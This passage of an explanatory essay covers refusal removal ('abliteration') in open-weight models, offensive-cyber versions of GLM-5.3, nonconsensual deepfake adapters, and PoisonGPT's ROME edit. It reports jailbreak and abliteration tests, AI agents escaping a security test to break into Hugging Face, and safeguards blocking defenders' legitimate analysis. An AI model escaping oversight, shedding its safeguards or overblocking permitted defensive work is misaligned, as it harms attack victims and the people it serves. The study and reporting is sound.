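Heretic matters more in two other situations. When a developer releases a more capable model, the public no longer has to wait for a skilled hobbyist to remove its refusals, so any period in which only the safe version is available shrinks to hours. If Hugging Face removed every abliterated model, people with Heretic could make their own from the originals, which would still be available. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available to the public even if platforms take abliterated models down.

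The Combating Terrorism Center article concludes that safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model, so a release may be "catastrophically irreversible". It recommends that developers test how well a model resists abliteration before publishing it. Such tests would be useful, but a model that resists current methods may not resist later ones, and the developer can't recall it after release. Developers deciding whether to release a model would do better to consider what it can do without refusals, since, going by Weidmann's timing, someone may be running that version the same day.

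## The offensive-cyber versions of GLM-5.3, 2026

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, announced an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights until later that month because the model was better at hacking than the company had planned. Within days of the weights' release, independent builders published versions with the refusals removed, and some advertised theirs for offensive hacking.

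The criminal chatbots of 2023 rarely produced a working attack, but GLM-5.3 could write one against a major web browser, so whether it refused mattered much more.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Hackers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone misuse a program, and then write exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. Defenders need to find vulnerabilities as much as attackers do, since nobody can fix a flaw without finding it. They have less need to write exploits, though they sometimes write one to prove that a flaw is serious.

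GLM-5.3 was better than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, according to Z.ai's published scores, which Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3*. On CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities, it scored 84.5, up from 77.2 and slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On ExploitGym, another exploit test, the score with a two-hour limit rose from 29 to 105, although noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai adjusted the limit to each model's writing speed, so it was not two hours of actual time. GLM-5.3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at writing exploits.

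On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Z.ai used the delay to test the model with vetted security partners and strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company presented the release as a gift to defenders, who needed an "open shield", and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

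The delay was a much shorter version of OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2. Its exact length is uncertain, because noze dates the weights' release to 25 August, three days before Z.ai's deadline, while Cornelißen dates it to 28 August. Two weeks may have given the partners time to find some flaws before attackers had the model. The delay could do little for the safeguards, because Z.ai was strengthening refusals in weights that anyone would soon be able to download and modify.

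### What the builders said they were for

Except for one clause with a $10 billion threshold, Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 closely follows the MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell what they download. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of the model were online within days.

A builder with the username Audnai put several offensive-cyber versions of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, including one labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found models from other uploaders, some based on DeepSeek's, that also advertised hacking in their names or descriptions. The builders usually called this offensive security, the industry's term for attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. Companies pay for these penetration tests, and people who study malware sometimes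 need samples to practise on.

The performance figures come from the builders themselves. Audnai claims that one version of GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Another uploader describes a version as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and says that in tests it produced working keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types), ransomware and tools for guessing passwords. A penetration tester might use keyloggers and password-guessing tools. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is harder to explain as part of work for clients, though a team might want a harmless imitation to test its backups.

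Most people could not run any of these models at home. Cornelißen puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes of memory, while the compressed version of Mistral's model described earlier fits in 12. Anyone with less than the minimum has to rent computers or pay a company that already has them.

### Abliteration AI

Abliteration AI, the Palo Alto start-up that shares its name with the technique, launched a modified GLM-5.3 on 31 August. It does not publish the weights. Customers pay to send requests to the company's computers, as they would with ChatGPT. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) notes that the company says it made the edits itself, a claim outsiders can't check.

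The company advertises the model for offensive cyber operations, red teaming (playing the attacker in a security exercise) and testing AI agents. It says demand for agent testing is strong. For example, a bank that lets an AI agent handle payments wants to know whether a cleverly worded message could make the agent send money to the wrong person. To find out, testers have to write many such messages, and they can't use a model that refuses to write them.

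Abliteration AI still blocks sexual content involving children and content about self-harm, and the model cannot make images or video. Business customers can add their own rules and keep logs. But the company does not require standard identity checks, and for ordinary access it stores neither requests nor answers. The lack of stored records protects security firms whose requests describe a client's weaknesses, but investigators may also find very little if a customer uses the model to break into a hospital.

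Abliteration AI runs the model itself, so it could monitor its customers closely, but it chooses not to. It argues that identity checks are a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse, and that access barriers could exclude smaller providers. The first point is partly right, since a name does not reveal intent. But Hartford's rule that users are responsible for what they do is hard to apply without knowing who they are.

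商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports two objections to the launch. Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, was alarmed that an American company could sell dangerous capabilities without any regulation, and that American technology was helping to develop and run such models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, feared a "nightmare scenario" and a grey market where companies could buy jailbroken models.

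McGuire is right about the gap in the rules, since the government's voluntary framework for checking new models excludes open ones. But Abliteration AI is easier to regulate than Audnai would be, because it has a California office, paying customers and a service it could shut down. Similar features made WormGPT vulnerable to the bad publicity that closed it.

Publicity has not had that effect here. In October the company launched a cheaper version. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, Wright (2026) called the timing the worst possible. That week researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and some owners had taken their sites offline while they applied the fix. After a disclosure like this, attackers race to write exploits before everyone has updated. A model that writes exploits without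 refusing is especially useful then, both to attackers and to defenders who want to check whether a fix works.

### Anthropic's tests

On 29 September Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Five months earlier, the company had restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated exploits unaided. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind, but that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". They measured how often the model could write an exploit and, separately, how often it would cooperate with an attacker.

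They first tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, giving it known bugs in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. They counted an attempt as a success only if it produced a complete exploit. According to Vonk, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12 percent. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

An exploit for a known bug mainly threatens people who have not updated, because developers have usually fixed the bug in the latest version, so this 12 percent is not the chance that someone browsing the web gets hacked. But an attacker needs only one success and can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12 percent chance, the probability of at least one success in ten would be 1 − (1 − 0.12)^10, or about 72 percent. The true figure for a particular bug could be far higher or lower, because the successes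 may have been concentrated on the easier bugs.

Two other organisations published ExploitBench scores for the same model. One of them, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.3 two weeks before Anthropic's report appeared. The scores look inconsistent because the testers counted different things.

| Tester | What the score counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
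| Z.ai | The company's own score | 54.4 | GLM-5.2: 24.4 |
| CAISI | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |

CAISI and Anthropic both tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get those results.

Anthropic also tested the models on 100 tasks that involved taking full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 completed 4 percent and Mythos Preview 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model completed none. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that a threshold has been crossed. The difference of four successes between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the Japanese and American government results.

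The most worrying result came when one of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several bugs that nobody had reported and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. No fix existed, so updating the browser would not have protected anyone. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. This was a single session run by an expert, so it is weak evidence of how often an amateur would succeed.

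A real break-in usually takes several steps, such as getting into one machine and then moving to others. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks of this kind, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. Irregular had not seen an openly available model do better. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would also cause problems for an attacker using it.

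Anthropic's second test measured whether GLM-5.3 would comply with requests to carry out attacks. The model refused when the researchers asked it outright to attack a critical system. They then tried three ways of bypassing the refusals in a simulated scenario, running each 50 times. Two methods that did not change the model's weights worked in 64 and 92 percent of runs. The third, abliteration, which alters the weights to remove refusals, worked in all 50.

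Stokel-Walker slightly overstates the last result by describing it as compliance with all harmful requests. On a separate set of clearly harmful requests, the abliterated model still refused between 2 and 12 percent, down from over 90 percent before the edit. Audnai's figure of 7.5 percent falls within that range, so it is at least believable. The edited model also did as well as the original on science questions, which suggests the edit left its knowledge intact. However, writing exploits is a different skill, and Fafuła's study found changes that tests of knowledge had missed.

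Anthropic competes with Z.ai, keeps its own weights private and sells access to models that cost more. Vonk points out that the report also ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which may be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". These interests affect how Anthropic framed the measurements, but they don't make the measurements wrong. CAISI, which has no model to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

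Fasano and colleagues write that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. An outsider could not attempt two of the three attacks on Claude, because one requires the weights and Anthropic's service does not permit the other. The comparison therefore mostly shows the advantage of keeping weights private. The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is also harsh for a model that originally refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. If it means only that people can remove the refusals, it applies to every open-weight model and is a criticism of open release rather than of Z.ai.

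Anthropic's report came out on the day the heads of the leading American AI companies met President Trump at the White House and agreed to keep America ahead in AI. Two days later, Wright (2026) argued in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that fears about open-weight models were at least as much about winning the AI race as about safety. A company can have both motives, and one that loses customers to GLM-5.3 may still be right about what the model can do.

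### One removal in October

In early October, Hugging Face removed the version that Audnai had labelled for offensive cyber use. The company did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that model and not others.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or generate malicious code, so the maker's intent matters. An abliterated model can do these things even if its maker did not intend it to. A label that mentions offensive hacking is therefore useful evidence of intent, as Last's adverts for WormGPT were.

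But if Hugging Face removed the model because of its label, it should have removed others too. On 11 November it still hosted the version whose uploader boasted of ransomware, which seems a clearer breach. It also hosted Audnai's other abliterated GLM-5.3, which people could download after accepting conditions, and Audnai's "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese open-weight model. Perhaps the removed model was the only one anybody complained about. Without an explanation from Hugging Face, uploaders can only guess at the rule, and they may conclude that a less provocative name would help them avoid removal.

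A rule about what a model can do would be harder to evade, but it would also cover far more than the hacking versions, because any version of GLM-5.3 without refusals can write exploits, whatever its uploader calls it. A strict reading might even cover Z.ai's original, since Anthropic got around its refusals most of the time without changing the weights.

People who build or study these tools disagree about what Hugging Face should do. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn". Weidmann's description suits a chatbot that explains how a poison works, but it poorly describes a model that can spend a day looking for browser flaws and then build the attack itself.

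Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks the hub makes a difference even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. He called free distribution of such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". His argument is stronger for GLM-5.3 than for the small models that people modify with Heretic on a laptop. Abliterating a model this large takes data-centre hardware and some experience, so a finished version saves an attacker real work.

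### Do defenders need models that do not refuse?

Hugging Face had reason to sympathise with the builders. In July 2026 AI agents broke into its systems, and the company later learned that they were OpenAI's and had escaped from a security test. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack data, including commands and exploit code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, because automatic filters cannot easily tell a defender studying an exploit from an attacker building one.

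The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers without sharing stolen credentials and attack records with anyone else. Four days after the company disclosed the breach, Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, urged every corporate security team to prepare its own open model so that it would not discover during an attack that a commercial service would not help.

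David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the incident on 19 July to argue that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handled without trouble, and that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He also wrote that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. That figure comes from one developer who used the model, and nobody has published enough detail to compare the models fairly.

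The July incident is good evidence that commercial safeguards can block defenders when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that defenders need the abliterated models that followed. Hugging Face apparently got the help it needed from the ordinary version of GLM-5.2, with its refusals in place. Sacks was asking American companies to make their models refuse less, not defending versions that refuse almost nothing. If those companies took his advice, fewer defenders would have reason to look for a Chinese model with its refusals removed.

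Some defensive work, such as penetration testing, requires attacking a client's systems, and the ordinary GLM-5.3 refuses some direct requests to attack. Developers can check who these users are and give them a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a small security firm may not get into such a programme, or may not get in quickly enough. A downloadable model is immediately available to that firm and to everyone else on the same terms.

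George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in Barcelona in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He exaggerates a little, and his company sells protection against the threat he described. CAISI placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models overall, and it scored 9.4 percent on ExploitGym, where the top model scored 44.4 percent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, but it cites American and British tests of a different model, Kimi K3, conducted in July, before GLM-5.3. In their reported remarks, neither Kurtz nor Woodward cited an attack carried out with a modified GLM-5.3.

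Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Even a lag of a few months is short. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release in the spring, and by the end of August anyone with the hardware could download a model close to it in capability.

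An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should put more effort into securing computer systems. That is sensible advice for the long run, but delay still has value. While defenders have a capable model and most attackers do not, defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. With GLM-5.3, the builders left almost no time for this before publishing a version that would attack on request.

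## Image models built to undress or imitate real people

Hobbyists who adapt image models often choose a target before they start, whereas someone who downloads a hacking version of GLM-5.3 still has to choose one. The hobbyists make a separate file for each person, usually a woman who never agreed to it, and name the file after her.

### How a model learns one face

An image model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's written description, until a picture is left. Developers train it to do this using pictures to which they have added noise. A trained model can produce convincing skin, hair and light, but it can't reliably depict a particular person who rarely appeared in its training pictures.

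A LoRA adapter, the same kind of small add-on file that people use to change language models, can enable an image model to generate a specific person's face. A few pictures of the person are enough to train it, because the model can already generate people in general and only has to learn what distinguishes this one. With the adapter, the model can put that person's face into scenes that none of the pictures showed.

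One hobbyist can make many adapters because only the training pictures change from one to the next. The files are also easy to share and combine. Someone can add an adapter that imitates a real woman to an image model that someone else trained on pornography, and so produce sexual images of her even if the adapter's maker never made one and the model's maker never heard of her.

Fake nudes are much older than this technology, but they used to take skill or money. An article published by USENIX, an association for computing researchers, reports that people who took commissions on a deepfake forum charged an average of $87.50 for a video. The average was 64 cents at 20 "nudification" websites, which turn an uploaded photo of a person into a fake nude. The prices aren't strictly comparable, because a video takes more work than a still picture, but the websites also removed the need to find a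 willing expert.

### Civitai and its bounties

Civitai, founded by Justin Maier in 2022, became the main place to share image models. According to LA Weekly, the site had 23.2 million visits a month by April 2024. Civitai raised $5.1 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, which also gave Hartford his grant. Users could download models or generate pictures on the site, and they paid with a virtual currency called Buzz.

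Civitai had trouble with abuse early on. 404 Media found that executives at OctoML, which generated Civitai's pictures, had said some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies then introduced new safeguards.

Civitai also let users post bounties, offering Buzz to whoever made the best version of a model they described, which could be of a specific real person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes at least one bounty for a private person with no significant online presence. Such a bounty lets someone with a grudge but no technical skill hire a stranger to make the model.

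### What the Oxford researchers counted

The best figures on image models of real people come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study. It collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. There were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Four fifths were labelled as LoRA adapters.

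The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half had uploaded only one model, the other half averaged about 23 each, and a single user had uploaded 975. Tips for all the models totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents a model, so they can't have been much of a motive, though some makers may have earned more from bounties or private commissions.

The researchers then looked more closely at 15,349 models from two popular open-weight families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They read each name and description to judge whether the model was meant to depict a real person.

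| Models of real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 | 799 of 7,119 |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 | 1,085 of 3,072 |

About 96 percent of these models depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December 44 percent of the Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted real people.

Not every model of a real person is meant for making sexual images, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not generate pictures to check. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 percent of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1 percent "nude" or "nsfw". These tags probably understate the sexual use, because Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders good reason to be discreet. The rule covered the example pictures on a model's page but not what the model could produce once downloaded. One uploader followed the rule but explained that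 the training pictures had been "nsfw". Nobody knows how many sexual images people made with these models, because they could make them on their own computers.

The term "celebrity" was also used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Civitai did much better at enforcing another rule, its ban on photorealistic depictions of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models built to make them, and the company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. Civitai could evidently keep out a category of model when it tried, at least when uploaders were open about what their models were for.

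### The payment companies step in

Civitai changed its rules on real people in 2025, when it risked losing the ability to take card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* covers the first round of changes, in which the site banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, stopped people from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find.

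This did not satisfy the payment companies. Civitai's card processor decided to stop serving it from 23 May, a decision LA Weekly attributes to discomfort with explicit AI content. On 22 May, Civitai announced in a *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image of a real person, which it described as a condition for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models and also blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

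Payment companies had more leverage over Civitai than its critics did, because the site could hardly sell Buzz without them. They did not have to identify any uploader or prove that anyone had been harmed. Bad publicity had closed WormGPT, also by putting pressure on one business, but Civitai had survived plenty of it.

Builders can fairly object that the ban went far beyond the abuse. It applied "regardless of context or rating", so it removed models for drawing a fully clothed politician in a satirical cartoon as well as models for faking nudes. The earlier round had banned fiction that involved no real person. A card processor doesn't have to hear appeals or explain its limits, and few people would want it to decide what artists may publish.

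The objection is weaker for models of real people than for the fiction. Hartford argued for uncensored models on the grounds that adults should decide what their own software does, but here the person harmed is someone else. A host also can't tell from an adapter whether the person it imitates consented. Requiring uploaders to prove consent would have been fairer than a total ban, but Civitai would have had to check tens of thousands of files within days to keep its talks going.

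### The banned models reappear on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files before deleting them. Users had already begun organising on Discord to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about 15 percent of the number of celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai, so the ban probably made many of them harder to find. But users may have saved other copies elsewhere, and people could find the ones on Hugging Face with a public search tool.

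The archivists moved their collection from Civitai, which had just started enforcing a ban, to Hugging Face, which already had one but rarely enforced it. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter than Civitai's had been. They prohibited sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and any content published without their consent. The Oxford researchers had found 197 models of real people there in December 2024 and thought all of them probably broke the second rule.

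The models were still up more than a week after 404 Media's report. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article by the AI policy news site Transformer, found dozens more that were explicitly for making pornography of famous women. One was for sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links, and by 24 July the company had removed some but left others, including a video model whose description referred to a film the actress had made at 15. It had not banned the handful of users who had uploaded most of the collection. A spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report what they found.

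That leaves much of the finding and reporting to journalists and victims. A woman can't report a model of herself that she has never heard of, and if she does find it, its uploader may have hundreds more of other women. Banning the most prolific uploaders would have removed many models at once with little effort, though the uploaders could have returned under new names.

### Politicians, and then anybody

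A year later, in June 2026, Transformer published another report, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. It describes one user with more than a dozen adapters explicitly meant for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The filenames showed that the adapters were for use with a model that mainly generates pornography. The targets included a former member of Trump's cabinet, sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of America's top judges. Transformer named only Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had already spoken publicly about what it was like to see such images of herself.

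Hugging Face did not reply before publication. It had removed some or all of the content belonging to the users Transformer identified in 2025, but most of their accounts still seemed to exist.

In July, Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* covered an investigation of Spaces, Hugging Face pages that let people run models in a web browser with no download or technical skill. Many Spaces edit photos. A user who uploads a picture of a neighbour or a classmate doesn't need an adapter, because the photo supplies the face.

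In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used a language model to read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3 percent appeared to check their output for explicit content, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers also gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman with a plain request to undress her, and seven complied.

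Finally, they published their own image-editing Spaces as decoys, which recorded what users submitted and always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week the decoys received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73 percent, or about 790, were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or sexualise the person in the photo, and 95 percent of those people were women. About 53 requests, 6.7 percent of the sexual ones, targeted a minor. Only 3.6 percent of all requests involved somebody recognisable.

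Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 percent a lower bound, since they had not advertised the decoys as sexual. The share may well be higher on openly sexual Spaces, but it could be below 73 percent on ordinary ones. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that identified users, so they don't know how many people sent the 1,081 requests. The constant error messages may have led some users to reword the same request several times. A language model classified the requests, and people checked only some of its decisions. Some of the photos may have shown people who don't exist. Even so, the decoys received dozens of requests to sexualise children in a week, though nobody had promoted them for that purpose, which suggests a serious problem.

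According to WIRED, most of the Spaces that AI Forensics tested presented themselves as general image editors, and their makers had added no safeguards. These Spaces were not deliberately misaligned models, but they are harder to police than adapters. A moderator can search for adapter files with an actress's name and the word "nude", but an editor that will undress anyone looks much like one that removes backgrounds. Uploaders of adapters are also learning to be less obvious. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on Hugging Face, with sample pictures that were suggestive but not nude.

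*Deepfakes on Demand* found that the victims were mostly actresses, musicians and online personalities, as one would expect when each person requires a separate adapter and its maker wants an audience. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, describes how targeting has spread from celebrities to ordinary people, with open-source tools and a community that makes images on request. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found that the more technically skilled makers tend to gather on forums like 4chan.

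### Could Hugging Face filter the requests?

Hugging Face did not at first answer WIRED's questions about moderation, although some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after WIRED contacted it. It later acknowledged a "gap" in how many developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards. It said it was working on the problem, but that filtering requests or scanning pictures across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan quoted both statements on 30 July in a letter released by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked what had prevented the company from filtering and how many such tools it had removed, and gave it until 20 August to answer.

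Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes into and comes out of a system. One filter would be unlikely to work on all of the roughly 1.5 million Spaces the company hosts, which strangers built in many different ways, but it wouldn't need to cover programs that translate text or identify birds. Hugging Face could start with the most popular image editors, which run on its own computers, and require their makers to use a filter. Stable Diffusion comes with one that detects explicit pictures, and the few Spaces with any moderation mostly use it. Such a filter would also block some legitimate work by artists and consenting adults, though they could still run a model at home. Abusers could do the same, but many of the people sending these requests presumably use Spaces because they can't or won't set up a model themselves.

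### Laws on the images and laws on the tools

American federal law deals mainly with the images. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in April 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, or to threaten to, whether the images are real or AI-generated, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Websites must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), from the face-recognition software vendor CaraComp, described the removal requirement as in force in October 2026 and reported that 48 of the 50 states had their own laws.

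The 48-hour rule helps someone whose picture is already circulating. It does much less about an adapter, which isn't a picture and may be hosted on a page with no explicit images. Transformer noted in June that the United States had not explicitly banned distributing these tools.

Civil-liberties groups objected to the removal rule before the Act passed. A website with two days to decide whether a complaint is genuine has a strong incentive to delete the picture without checking, so someone could use a false complaint to suppress a real and newsworthy picture. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a coalition that opposed this part of the bill. It also cites Ben Sobel's legal analysis of the constitutional problems with criminalising fake nudes that don't deceive anyone. A picture openly labelled as fake is harder to treat as fraud or defamation because it doesn't mislead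 viewers about its subject. But it can still humiliate her, which is a better reason than deception for a law against such pictures.

The critics also feared political abuse, since Donald Trump had promised to use the law for his own purposes. One journalist speculated that the Federal Trade Commission might investigate Wikipedia if trolls flooded it with deepfakes. Indicator took Trump's promise seriously but doubted he needed this law to pressure platforms, because Meta had changed its moderation to suit him before he took office.

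Britain has gone further and legislated against the tools themselves. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. Ministers later decided to ban nudification tools too. According to Transformer, the law against distributing them had passed by June 2026 but was not yet in force. WIRED reported in July that Britain planned to have a ban by the end of the year, so its status in December is uncertain. Once in force, prosecutors could use such laws against someone who uploads an adapter, even if they can't find a picture made with it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, also asks governments in its *AI CSAM Report 2026* to require developers to build in safety before they release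 a model.

The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It is now illegal to sell, deploy or use an AI system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel clause covers child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers also may not put a system on the market without adequate safeguards against producing such images, such as software that detects abuse (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

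*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) had described the argument that a ban on apps would miss the tools on Hugging Face. The final wording is broader and applies to any AI system, which seems to include a Space that undresses people on request. It is less clear whether the volunteer who built the Space or the company whose computers run it would be liable. An adapter is a harder case, since it generates nothing until somebody adds it to a model. The person who then makes the images would clearly be breaking the law, but a court might have to decide whether the person who uploaded the adapter had supplied an "AI system".

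Enforcement of the ban depends on national authorities. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had complained a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that in July, before the ban took effect, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content online.

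The investigations of Civitai and Hugging Face don't name anyone prosecuted for making or hosting one of these models. American authorities have seized several websites that hosted sexual deepfakes, according to WIRED, but those sites distributed finished images rather than models. The user who had uploaded 975 celebrity models to Civitai could no longer publish them there, and no other penalty appears in the public record.

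## Models made harmful to demonstrate or study a danger

Some people build harmful models as a warning. In July 2023 Mithril Security, a small company, altered an open-weight model to give one false answer, uploaded it to Hugging Face under a misleading name, and explained on its blog what it had done. Mithril did this solely to demonstrate a danger, whereas Kilcher had defended GPT-4chan partly as research. Academic groups and AI companies also make harmful models as demonstrations, and they differ widely in how much they publish.

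### PoisonGPT and the man on the moon

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that wants a chatbot to teach history and downloads GPT-J, the model Kilcher had used. A student asks who first set foot on the moon, and the chatbot answers Yuri Gagarin. It gets the next question right, so nobody suspects anything.

Mithril made the change with Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, a published method for altering a single factual statement in a finished model. One table of weights inside the network, W, works roughly like a lookup table. When the model reads "the first man who landed on the moon", earlier layers turn the phrase into a list of numbers, k. Multiplying W by k gives a second list, which leads the later layers to "Neil Armstrong". The editor calculates a list v that would lead them to "Yuri Gagarin" instead, then changes the table so that k produces v. In simplified form, the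 new table is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) multiplied by (k · x)/(k · k), which is zero if x is at right angles to k. An unrelated question therefore gets almost the same answer as before, though a closely related one may change too. The full method also takes account of the inputs the table usually receives, so as to disturb them less.

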